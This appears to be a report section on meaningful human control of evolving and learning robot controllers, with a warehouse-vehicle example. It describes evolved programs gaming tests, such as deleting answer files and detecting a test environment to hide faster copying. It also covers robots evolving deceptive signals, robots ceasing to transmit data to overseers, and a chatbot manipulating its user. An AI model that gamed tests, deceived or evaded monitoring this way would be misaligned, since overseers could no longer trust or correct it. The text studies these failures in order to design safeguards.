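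### Evolved controllers that people can read

People can check an evolved controller more easily if it consists of readable instructions. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, researchers tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but researchers who inspected them found that they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring routine then gave it and all the others full marks.

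For robots, a common readable form is the behaviour tree, a branching plan that the robot runs through many times a second. The vehicle's tree might have three branches, which it tries in order until one applies:

1. If a person is within two metres, stop.
2. If the vehicle is carrying a pallet, drive to the drop-off point.
3. Otherwise, drive to the next pallet.

Recombination can swap branches between two trees, and mutation can change a number or the order of the branches. If a mutation changes 2 metres to 0.2, a site manager can see the fault without a test drive. A mutation that swaps the first two branches is easier to miss, because every instruction is still there even though a loaded vehicle never reaches the one about people.

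Lehman and colleagues describe a real case in which order mattered. An evolved set of rules for a signal-switching task passed every possible test, although it seemed to contain too few rules to work. The experimenters examined the code and found that it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. They could work this out because there were few rules. Evolved programs often accumulate instructions that do nothing, so designers who want people to be able to read them usually have to penalise length or trim the result. Even when a tree is readable, the manager can learn little from it about a condition such as "a person is within two metres" if a neural network determines whether that condition is met.

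Still, a behaviour tree seems a better choice than a neural network for the parts of a controller that affect people's safety. The designers can also prevent the search from changing or moving the tree's first branch, so that the branch acts as a simple shield. Whatever detects people then needs the same protection.

### Evolved swarms

People cannot tell what twenty vehicles will do together just by reading one controller. Silva and colleagues point out that there is no general way to work out what each robot should do from the behaviour people want from the group, which is one reason researchers evolve swarm controllers. In a 2003 experiment, three robots with minimal infrared sensors evolved to move in formation. They took on different roles depending on their relative positions and earlier interactions. Someone who tested a single robot would not have seen these roles.

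Most experiments with evolved swarms have taken place in simulation or in small laboratory arenas, but in 2016 Duarte and colleagues ran a swarm of surface robots on open water. They evolved separate controllers for returning home, gathering, spreading out and monitoring an area, then combined these into an environmental monitoring mission. Dividing the mission this way helps people keep control, because they can test each collective behaviour before combining it with the others.

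The choice of whom to score also matters. Lehman and colleagues recount experiments by Mitri and others with small wheeled robots that earned fitness for finding food and avoiding poison. Red lights represented both, and a robot could tell them apart only up close. Each robot also had a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which guided the others. Under competition, some populations evolved to show blue at the poison after their rivals had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food. Other robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the rest could not see them.

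Nobody had rewarded misleading signals. Suppose the vehicles in version C tell one another about blocked aisles, and each one's fitness is the number of deliveries it makes. A controller that falsely reports an aisle as blocked may then leave more offspring, because its vehicle has the aisle to itself. Scoring the fleet by its total deliveries would remove most of that advantage.

### The risks and measures proposed by Eiben and colleagues

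So far, only controllers have evolved in the warehouse. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers robots whose bodies evolve too, and which reproduce in the physical world. A computer would mutate or recombine the parents' genotypes, and 3D printers and robot arms would build the offspring. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people build an evolutionary system that then builds the robots, which leaves people with less influence over the final product. Evolution produces many failures for each success, so many of the robots will be arbitrary, and large changes can arise unpredictably when an existing feature takes on a new function.

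They distinguish three kinds of risk:

- **Multiplication:** the population grows out of control and uses up space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips fields although no single locust is dangerous.
- **Maladaptation:** features evolve that help with the robots' task but harm people. Robots that need stones might dismantle houses, for example.
- **Domination:** the robots become superior to people in some respect and begin to arrange human life, perhaps benevolently, so that people lose some of their autonomy.

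Eiben and colleagues argue that robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, since ants and wasps achieve much through numbers and cooperation. The argument is convincing for multiplication and maladaptation. Domination seems much more speculative, because it would mostly require abilities far beyond an insect's. Maladaptation is the best supported of the three risks, because simulated evolution already produces it whenever a fitness function leaves out something that matters.

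Eiben and colleagues first propose restricting reproduction to a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many it builds each day, test each one before release and use a "kill switch" to stop all reproduction. A fleet of twenty robots that doubled every week would exceed 20,000 after ten weeks, but would reach only 120 if a facility built ten a week instead. Robots might find another way to reproduce. Eiben and colleagues consider this very unlikely, but suggest making every robot dependent on an ingredient whose supply people control. A more immediate limitation is that the kill switch would stop only reproduction, so robots already at work would need their own stop buttons.

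Eiben and colleagues' second measure is to predict where evolution is heading, using simulations and detailed records of what the robots sense, do and communicate. They admit that this is not yet possible, and that there may be fundamental limits to prediction when robots interact in a changing environment. But they argue that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail. They also think it fairly realistic that robots will stop sharing their data. This could begin with a mutation that disables a transmitter. If staff withdraw robots because of what the data reveal, robots that don't transmit will survive more often. Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft, but expect it to solve the problem only partly. Staff could also withdraw any robot that stops transmitting.

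The third measure is to build in certain values, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, robots might have no tendency to reproduce outside the facility. But a value stored in an evolving robot can change like any other feature. Someone would have to check that every new robot still has it, and engineers would need new techniques to combine fixed values with features that evolve.

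None of the three measures stops people from growing fond of robots. Features such as big eyes or appealing sounds may evolve because people give better treatment to robots that have them. Someone might give such a robot extra energy or let it reproduce, or might hesitate to use the switch.

### A safety test is also a form of selection

If staff test new robots and release only those that pass, the test helps determine which robots have offspring. Charles Ofria used a similar test in an experiment with self-copying computer programs, which Lehman and colleagues describe. To prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, he had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

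Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and copy quickly otherwise. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped but did not stop the rise. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so a program that performed such a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any running program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

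Suppose a batch contains ten unsafe controllers. Nine drive too close to people in straight aisles, and the test catches this type 95 per cent of the time. One drives too close only after another vehicle has blocked its route, and the test catches this type 20 per cent of the time. On average, 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 controllers of the first type pass and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 of the second. The test is clearly worth having, since only 1.25 of the ten pass. But the second type now makes up 0.8/1.25, or 64 per cent, of the unsafe controllers that pass, compared with 10 per cent of those in the original batch. This shift does not require any program or robot to have a goal of deceiving its testers.

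If the operator freezes the survivors, the process ends there. If they reproduce and pass on their type, about 64 per cent of the next unsafe controllers will be of the hard-to-detect type. After a second test, that type makes up 97 per cent of the unsafe controllers that pass. The same test catches 87.5 per cent of unsafe controllers in the first round, 47 per cent in the second and about 23 per cent in the third. A maker who quoted the first figure in a safety document would soon be greatly overstating how many unsafe controllers the test catches.

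The shift is slower if offspring often differ from their parents. De Carlo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Real Robot Reproduction*, measured how strongly evolving robots inherited various traits and found that this depended heavily on how the genotype encoded the robot. An indirect encoding led to lower heritability and bigger changes between generations. That would make it harder for evasive behaviour to spread, but tests of the parents would also reveal less about their offspring.

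One remedy is to add a second test with different weaknesses. If it catches 95 per cent of the hard-to-detect type and only 20 per cent of the common one, and its errors are independent of the first test's, then on average 0.36 controllers of the common type and 0.04 of the hard-to-detect type pass both tests, so the hard-to-detect type stays at 10 per cent of the unsafe survivors. Any type that both tests miss will still spread, so testers should keep changing the situations they use. They should also repeat each test, because a controller that misbehaves half the time has a one in two chance of passing a single trial but only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

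Keeping some tests out of selection would also help. Staff could apply them to a sample of released robots and use the results only to decide whether to halt evolution. If these results got worse while the routine results stayed good, the population would probably be adapting to the routine test. Monitoring robots in use can serve the same purpose. Following Ofria's example, the operator would withdraw an unsafe vehicle and its relatives, which requires a complete record of inheritance. The most reliable remedy is to limit the number of generations between thorough inspections, since the effect grows with every round of selection.

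*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers the same problem for AI systems in general. In its mathematical model, people penalise the replication of systems that they judge to be pursuing their own ends. If this control is strong enough, serving people can benefit a system even where it would otherwise be a disadvantage. However, a system might also replicate by only appearing to serve people, or through channels that they do not control. The penalty lasts only as long as the control does, so good behaviour under human selection does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

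### Who would be in control, and might the robots deserve protection?

Eiben and colleagues judge their proposals by the conditions of tracking and tracing, and they also require monitoring, which they compare to following a parcel in transit. They conclude that the measures would do much to meet the tracking condition. Staff in the central facility could see which robots it produced, predictions would indicate where evolution was going, and people could stop the process if it no longer served human interests. They say tracing still needs development because nobody yet understands or controls the evolutionary process well enough.

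Their verdict on tracking seems somewhat generous, because being able to see that robots have stopped responding to human reasons doesn't make the robots respond to them. One can reply that tracking applies to the whole system of people and machines, and that a facility that stops in time does respond to those reasons. But this depends on somebody noticing the problem, and selection may favour robots whose problems are hard to notice.

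On tracing, Eiben and colleagues question how far the designers of the genetic code and of the mutation and recombination procedures can be responsible for effects several generations later. One advantage over biological evolution, they note, is that people can log every genotype and family tree, examine a new genotype before building the robot, and destroy the genotype if it fails a safety test. Although the designers cannot predict the fortieth generation, they can decide whether forty generations will run without an inspection. It seems fair to hold them responsible for that decision and for the kinds of harm it made likely, as with the training team that sets a penalty too low.

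They then consider the opposite concern, that people might owe something to the robots. In their view, reproduction is the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology, and these robots would be products of evolution as well as human design. People might come to see them as a form of artificial life and feel obligations like those they feel towards whales or dogs. It would then be unclear whether using the kill switch meant turning off a machine or killing a living being, and treating it as killing could restrict the measures that keep people in control.

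This argument is about what people may come to feel, and it gives little reason to think they would be right. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, and hospital staff kill them without moral doubts. Many people believe that dogs deserve protection because dogs can suffer, but a robot does not gain the ability to suffer merely by having parents. People's feelings would be especially poor evidence here because robots may evolve to be lovable, as Eiben and colleagues themselves warn. If there were independent reasons to think such robots could suffer, the objection to the kill switch would be serious, and it would be better to settle the question before building a population of them.

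### How close is physical robot evolution?

In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected that the first robots to reproduce and evolve more or less autonomously would arrive within a decade. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that real robots did not seem able to do this as of 2022. Evolution usually takes place in a simulator, and people build only the best result.

A few projects have gone further. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* reports a "mother robot" that designs and assembles simple moving machines, which then go automatically to a test area. *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017) describes a system where robots share a habitat and two of them can agree to have offspring, without a central cycle of selection and reproduction. Such a system would lack much of the oversight that Eiben and colleagues want from a central facility. De Carlo's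 thesis also includes a proof of concept for evolution in the real world.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration, built a fabricator in which a robot arm automatically assembles robots from 3D-printed bodies, motors and sensors. Printing one body takes about four hours, and a laboratory can expect to make about ten robots a week. A person has to watch the assembly because one error can cause a series of others. In the project's main experiment with physical robots, evolution ran for four generations of five robots each.

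Simulated evolution works on a much larger scale. A typical run in *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026) involves 200 bodies in each of 50 generations, or 10,000 in total. At ten robots a week, building that many would take about 19 years. *Real-World Robot Evolution* discusses the concern that physical evolution will work only if it can succeed with very few trials. Evolving bodies is difficult even in simulation, where *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) found that the search does not reliably favour the bodies with the most potential.

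The best-known recent robots of this kind are the "legged metamachines" in Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026). They are built from half-metre modules, each with its own motor, battery and computer. The team searched for designs in simulation and built the best ones with three, four and five legs. These machines ran over gravel, mud and tree roots, and kept moving after losing a leg. The university attributes the designs to an evolutionary algorithm, but the technical paper, *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), describes a search over encoded designs by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which candidate to try next. The team used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each design.

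People bolt these machines together from modules. Yu and colleagues state that the machines cannot yet reconfigure themselves, repair damage by taking in new modules or make copies of themselves. According to New Atlas, they have no outward-facing sensors, so they cannot see obstacles or people. People can control them by testing a few frozen policies and keeping the machines away from anyone they could hurt.

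Writers on robotics now also use "self-evolving" for machines that have no offspring. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), the term covers a robot that updates its policy, memory, skills or model of its own body after deployment, which is continuing learning, as in version B. The household robot in *RoboRSI* (2026) improved at tidying a floor, though not steadily, over 104 physical runs and 24 hours of operation. People on site confirmed each object it put away. Changes to hardware are further off. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats them as a longer-term target and would require every change to pass simulation, software and physical safety tests. *Physical AI* also treats machines that can redesign both their software and their hardware as a prospect.

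Runaway multiplication is therefore a remote risk as long as each new body takes hours of printing and a person's attention. Version C has neither constraint, because its vehicles exchange only software, which takes seconds to copy. Researchers were evolving controllers directly on physical robots in the 1990s, and Silva and colleagues mention runs of up to ten days. By 2002 others had spread the process across groups of robots that exchanged genetic information when they met. A warehouse operator could do the same today with ordinary vehicles and a wireless network, and would then face the problem that tests select for behavior they fail to detect.

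## How have the accounts been turned into requirements that can be checked?

Before an engineer can test whether a system "responds to the relevant moral reasons", she needs a limit to set, a quantity to measure or a record to keep. Several groups, most of them at Delft, where the tracking and tracing conditions come from, have tried to derive such requirements from those conditions. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found broad agreement on the ideal of meaningful human control but no consensus on how to put it into practice.

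### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, brainstormed what would make the two conditions achievable and sorted the results into four properties. They illustrated the properties with a partly automated car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The first property is a set of morally grounded operating limits. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the limits to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure people but ought only to be used to drive nails. The designers would list the people, objects and relationships at the site, then use interviews and workshops to find out what matters to those affected. They would also build in a mechanism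 to keep the machine within the limits, like the protection system in some aircraft that stops pilots from steering the plane outside its safe range. Such mechanisms work well for limits on place and speed, but moral limits are much harder to enforce. The group expects moral limits to stay blurred, so people should decide when the system may depart from them.

Second, people and machine need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. If a driver thinks the car is steering and the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. Designers must decide how much the machine has to represent, such as whether a car needs to estimate a pedestrian's age and intentions as well as her position and path. They must also check the machine's assumptions about people against how people behave. In the warehouse, an engineer could test how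 well pickers understand the vehicle by asking them to predict what it will do and counting how often they are right.

The third property puts responsibility in proportion to ability and authority. The group adopts an ordering from earlier work on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A car that alerts its driver at the last second violates this requirement, because she has the authority to steer but no time to do it. A company also violates it if a manager signs the hiring software's list without assessing anyone. An engineer can check part of the requirement by measuring how long a person needs to react and comparing that with the time available.

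The last property requires explicit links from the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about design, deployment or use should be aware of that responsibility at the time. People also have to log these decisions so that an investigator can find the ones that led to any given outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but think nobody could inspect tracing without it.

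In their view, a system must have all four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having them may not be enough. Deciding how much of each property is enough requires a close study of the case. The list is therefore more useful for finding what a system lacks than for showing that it is under control, though researchers have since used the list in a driving experiment.

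### Which reasons come first?

A system can have all four properties in theory while the people around it want different things. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose a scale for sorting these people's reasons. The scale extends John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which separates operating the pedals and wheel, manoeuvring in traffic, and planning the trip. It adds social norms and values, and covers designers, policymakers and society as well as the driver.

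Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the behaviour, such as an intention to steer right, while distal reasons are more complex and further removed, such as a plan to get home safely or a traffic law. Reasons only need to be ordered from proximal to distal, so nobody has to assign them numbers.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car did respond to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal in time. But it did not respond to a more distal reason, his intention to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor recognised that he was unready to take over, and so did not slow down and stop. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

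As an example of how to program priorities, they give two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

In their illustration, John is tired and tries to drive past a road accident. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. They say other rules could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

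For the warehouse vehicle, an engineer might rank four reasons: a picker's wish for it to stop, the supervisor's plan for the shift, the site manager's rules and the safety law. She could then write a test for each pair that might conflict, up to six in all. This seems to be the most practical use of the scale.

The two rules are less convincing, because how far a reason is from the behaviour does not determine how much it matters. If a picker waves at the vehicle to stop, her wish conflicts with the supervisor's more distal plan to finish an order by noon. Under the first rule, the vehicle disregards her wish unless somebody has also given it a still more distal rule that overrides the plan.

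### Scores and grids

Other frameworks focus on the people involved. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a cascade model for measuring the tracing condition in automated driving. Evaluators identify the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. They then assess how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, which produces a score for the system. The score makes it easy to compare two designs, or the same design before and after a training course.

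However, a single score can hide a moral disagreement. Suppose evaluators rate the warehouse on a scale from 0 to 5, giving the manufacturer's engineer 5, the site manager 4, and the shift supervisor 0 because she cannot react in time. The average is 3 and the lowest score is 0. Anyone who reports the average assumes that the engineer's knowledge makes up for the supervisor's inability to intervene. Ekelhof's account of control spread over an organisation might allow this, but Roff and Moyes's demand for timely intervention would not, so the evaluators would be taking a side in that dispute when they chose a formula.

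Tracking scores similarly depend on whose reasons the evaluators count. A vehicle that stays one metre away from people might score well if the evaluators ask the site manager and badly if they ask pickers who want two metres. The scores also depend on what the evaluators think a reason is. Veluwenkamp argued that tracking cannot help identify who is responsible if moral reasons are the same for everyone, so a combined score for control and responsibility would depend on a disputed moral theory. Evaluators can reduce these problems by publishing each person's score, whose reasons they counted and how they combined the results.

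The Comprehensive Human Oversight framework uses a grid instead of arithmetic. Calvert reports that Verdiesen and colleagues developed it for autonomous weapons in 2021. The grid has three layers (the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them) and three phases (before, during and after deployment). Each of the nine resulting cells should contain some means of control. For instance, rules of engagement belong in the middle layer before deployment. For a fully autonomous weapon, two cells remain empty during deployment, because no operator controls its specific actions and no independent institution monitors them.

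In the warehouse, an inspector may approve the site beforehand and investigate an accident afterwards, but probably nobody outside the company watches during a shift. The grid makes that gap easy to see. It is less informative about the filled cells, because a supervisor with a stop button fills the middle cell whether or not she can press it in time.

### Calvert's principles

Calvert combined these and other proposals into nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing themselves. The other seven ask a designer to:

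- distinguish people close to the machine's operation from more distant ones, such as regulators;
- describe the whole system, including its parts and how they interact;
- use meaningful human control both to design a system and to evaluate it in use;
- provide for updates to the machine and to people's skills;
- involve a broad range of affected people in design and evaluation;
- make clear what the operator and the machine each do;
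- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

Redundancy is an addition to the theory. In the warehouse, it might be a bumper that cuts the motor even if the network and the supervisor both fail.

Calvert derived the principles from work on defence, automated driving and healthcare. He chose these from seven safety-critical fields because their research on meaningful human control was the most advanced, and left out energy and manufacturing, among others. This was a reasonable way to find good material, but the principles therefore have little support from the industries where a vehicle like this one would work. Weapons frameworks transfer even less easily. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), for example, covers awareness, the choice and preparation of weapons, control of the context, predictability and accountability.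 Calvert objects that it deals almost entirely with the operator and omits the many other people who can influence a weapon.

Frameworks for cars usually assume a driver who chose the trip and shares its risks. In a warehouse, the supervisor at the screen is safe, while the pickers share the floor with the vehicle every day and did not choose to work with it. They also adapt to the vehicle, which matters a great deal if it learns from them. Calvert suggests how to adapt his framework to a new field. Designers identify the field's laws and ethical constraints, decide where people must be able to intervene, and revise the result with those affected. His worked example is medical diagnosis, where a doctor, unlike a warehouse supervisor, has time to review each result before treatment.

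He leaves the technical side of tracking out of scope because it lies deep in the design of the machine. The technical side is the hardest part for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

Certification is another way to make control checkable. Calvert discusses a proposal by Cummings (2019) to certify that a weapon performs its task well rather than insist on human control, since people make mistakes too. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised from a distance. But engineers still lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously enough to certify them.

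### Control in symbols

Computer scientists have tried to define control precisely enough to prove things about it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider the simplest possible instruction, a request to shut down. They model it as a chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ stands for what the system does before the request. H is the person's request, and H = 0 means she asks for a shutdown. D₂ is the system's decision about whether to comply. S = 0 means the system has shut down, along with any other systems it has set up. D₂ and S are separate because a system might decide to shut down but be unable to. U measures how well things turn out for the person, with 0 as a neutral result.

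They define three requirements for a policy π:

- Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system is certain to shut down if somebody asks. The term "do" means that somebody makes the request whatever the circumstances, including those in which nobody normally would.
- Vigilance: if E^π[U | I] < E^π[U with S = 0 | I], then H = 0. Here I is the information the person has. She must ask for a shutdown whenever, given that information, continuing would on average be worse than stopping.
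- Caution: E^π[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not, on average, leave people worse off than the neutral result.

A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected utility of any such policy is at least neutral (E^π[U] ≥ 0). Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks for a shutdown and gets one. The result is therefore at least as good as if the system were always stopped, which is no worse than neutral because the policy is cautious.

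Without the caution requirement, a system could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to stop it. A warehouse vehicle that stops reliably when someone presses the stop button may still fail this requirement if it drops its one-tonne load each time.

Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what she really wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down at the right times, but it would still disobey if she simply wanted to be obeyed. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the person would do at least as well with the system as by shutting it down, under any change in what she wants that leaves her vigilant. This is close to the idea behind tracking, that a machine's behaviour should change when people's reasons do.

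To test whether a vehicle meets the definition of obedience, an engineer should press the stop button at random moments, including when nobody is in danger. A log of real emergencies in which the vehicle stopped shows only that it obeyed the requests people happened to make.

Under the definition of vigilance, learning can reduce control even if the supervisor does nothing differently. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and an injury is worth −10,000. Continuing is better than stopping only if the risk of injury is below about 1 in 10,000. When the supervisor sees a picker in the aisle, the risk with version B as delivered is 1 in 50,000. Continuing is worth about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she can let the vehicle drive on. After the vehicle has spent months learning to drive closer, the risk in the same situation is 1 in 5,000, and continuing is worth about 1 − 2 = −1. If she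 still lets it drive on, she is no longer vigilant, even though her screen shows the same picture and nobody has told her that the policy changed.

The approach has serious limits, most of which Carey and Everitt point out. Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the person's true values. Anyone who could write U down correctly could train the system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Obedience does not depend on values, but somebody must define "shut down", which is easy for a vehicle and hard for a system that runs an electricity network. Carey and Everitt propose training a system to maximise its reward subject to all three requirements, but this has the same difficulties. The model also contains only one person. If the site manager and the pickers disagree, someone must decide whose values U represents before the definitions can be applied.

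### Several rewards instead of one

Designers can keep some disagreements visible by giving a learner several reward functions, a method called multi-objective reinforcement learning. The vehicle might receive one reward for deliveries and another for keeping away from people. Each policy then has a list of values, V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …), instead of a single number.

The careful policy from the earlier example scores 30 pallets and no near misses an hour, while the fast one scores 45 pallets and 0.5 near misses. Neither is better on both counts, so somebody has to choose a rule for comparing them:

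- A weighted sum brings back the single reward, and with it the problem of choosing the right penalty.
- A limit of 0.1 near misses an hour rules out the fast policy, however many pallets it moves.
- Strict priority for safety also favours the careful policy. But if that policy had even one near miss a year, strict priority would favour a vehicle that never moved.

The limit seems the best of these for the warehouse, because a manager can understand it and sign it. The maker can also train several policies that balance speed and distance differently. The site manager could then switch to one that keeps more distance when a school class visits, without waiting for the maker to retrain the vehicle.

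Separate rewards do not make up for sensors that miss people beside the vehicle. The designers still have to decide which values get separate rewards, and the pickers may never hear of that decision.

### The four properties in the warehouse

The table applies the four properties to versions A and B. Its details are invented, but a real specification would need entries like these.

| Property | Version A, frozen | Version B, still learning | Once B's policy has changed |
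|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Separate software enforces the aisles, the day shift and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Tests show that the vehicle stays two metres from people. | The same, plus a list of what learning may change. | Aisles, hours and speed still hold. The evidence for two metres lapses. |
| Compatible representations | Staff know that it starts braking three metres from a person and cannot detect anyone behind a rack. Engineers have checked its assumptions about how pickers move. | The same on delivery, plus a warning that its driving will change. | Lapses. Staff expect the old behaviour, and the vehicle relies on pickers to step aside. |
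| Ability, authority and responsibility | The supervisor needs one second to stop it and has 1.5 seconds. The manager can close aisles. | The same on delivery, plus a person who may halt learning and restore an earlier policy. | The supervisor's ability lapses if she has less than a second. The manager can still close aisles. |
| Links to aware people | Names and dates for the reward, the tests, the release and the site limits. | The same, plus who allowed learning and a saved copy of each policy. | The records remain, but nobody has approved the policy now in use. |

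The supervisor's 1.5 seconds depend on when she can recognise a fault. Suppose the vehicle needs 0.75 metres to stop from full speed. If it normally starts braking three metres from a person, she can tell that something is wrong when it passes that point without braking. She then has (3 − 0.75)/1.5 = 1.5 seconds before it is too late to brake. If the vehicle learns to start braking at 1.5 metres, she has only (1.5 − 0.75)/1.5 = 0.5 seconds. She still has her button and her authority, but she can no longer prevent the collision, so she should not be responsible for preventing it.

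The change leaves only the limits that separate software enforces, the manager's power to close aisles, and the records of earlier decisions unaffected. Everything that depended on knowing how the vehicle behaves needs a new test. A sensible specification would therefore state which version of the policy each entry describes and how much the policy can change before the entry becomes invalid.

Version A's entries could also become wrong if a new type of rack or a new group of pickers is introduced. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's point that responsibility gaps arise less from learning than from opacity, complexity and unpredictability. A frozen network can still be opaque, complex and unpredictable.

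### Does learning improve control?

Calvert treats learning more favourably. He distinguishes explicit updates, in which designers or regulators deliberately change a system, from implicit ones, in which the user or the machine learns from experience. He says both can increase meaningful human control. He writes that if an automated vehicle uses AI, "it can be assumed that it is learning and improving", and that it will adhere better to human reasons as a result.

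This is plausible for users, though not certain. A supervisor who has watched the vehicle for a year will usually understand it better than a beginner. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that people also adapt in unwelcome ways, such as by speeding once a car helps them steer.

Calvert assumes, without showing it, that a machine that uses AI will learn to follow people's reasons more closely. Many AI policies are frozen and learn nothing after delivery. A policy that keeps learning gets better at collecting reward, which brings it closer to people's reasons only if the reward represents those reasons well. Version B earned more reward but left the supervisor too little time to intervene.

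The assumption will sometimes be true. If version B learned to detect crouching people, it would respond better to a reason that everyone in the warehouse shares. Tracking would improve, but tracing would get worse until somebody found out, because no one would accurately understand what the vehicle could do.

The necessary check fits within Calvert's framework, which calls for evaluation during use and a review of what the machine has learned. A rising reward is not evidence that learning has left control intact, so the site could repeat the delivery tests and ask the pickers again to predict what the vehicle will do. If the vehicle keeps its distance and the predictions are as accurate as before, that is some evidence that control is intact.

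## Which technical measures keep a learned controller within limits set by people?

Repeating the delivery tests can reveal that a vehicle has started driving too close to people, but it does not prevent this. To prevent it, engineers can put a limit into the training objective, check every action before the motors carry it out, or keep a simpler controller ready to take over. People can also correct a learner while it trains, stop it while it works, and decide which policies to release. These measures differ in what they guarantee, and most can enforce only reasons that somebody has already expressed as a number or a rule.

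### Limits on the average

In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner receives a cost as well as a reward. The designers define the cost, such as one point per near miss, and set a limit *d*. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where V(π) is the expected sum of rewards and C(π) the expected sum of costs. Many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust it as they go. They maximise V(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the price of one unit of cost. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while it respects it.

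This means the warehouse designers don't have to guess the right penalty. Suppose they allow 0.1 near misses an hour. While λ is below 30, the fast policy (45 pallets and 0.5 near misses an hour) scores best but exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 30, the careful policy (30 pallets and no near misses) scores best, and λ falls. The best solution within the limit mixes the two. If the vehicle drives fast a fifth of the time and carefully otherwise, it averages 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 30 = 33 pallets and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 near misses an hour.

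The mixture meets the limit exactly, but all the danger falls in the fast hours, when near misses occur at five times the limit. A picker who works only in those hours gets no benefit from the careful ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the standard method limits only the expected cost. If the site manager meant that nobody should face more than 0.1 near misses an hour, the designers would need separate limits for separate hours or aisles.

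In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on simulated robots. Without constraints, a four-legged robot exceeded a limit on its joint positions in 8.3 per cent of samples, when the target was 1 per cent. Their best version reduced this to 0.84 per cent and earned slightly more reward. But when they repeated the training with five random seeds, several runs of a simpler version exceeded the limit on joint torque. The method has a proof of convergence, but a manufacturer would still have to test each policy the method produces. Ding and colleagues also moved a policy from simulation to a real gear-assembly task, where they report more successes and lower peak contact forces.

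This kind of constraint can represent any reason that people can express as a countable event and a tolerable rate, but not a strict prohibition, because it permits any single violation as long as the average stays low. It also works poorly when the controller keeps learning, since λ rises only after violations have occurred. Constrained Policy Optimization, an alternative described in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, searches at each update for a better policy that stays close to the current one and keeps the predicted cost within the limit. In practice it solves this problem only approximately, and many small updates can still add up to a large change.

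### Shields that check each action

A shield checks each action, rather than an average over many, against a safety rule. Engineers write the rule in formal logic and model how the vehicle and its surroundings can move. From the model, they compute which actions in each state keep it possible to go on obeying the rule, and the shield blocks all others while the vehicle runs. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this lets an agent keep learning and exploring without breaking the rule.

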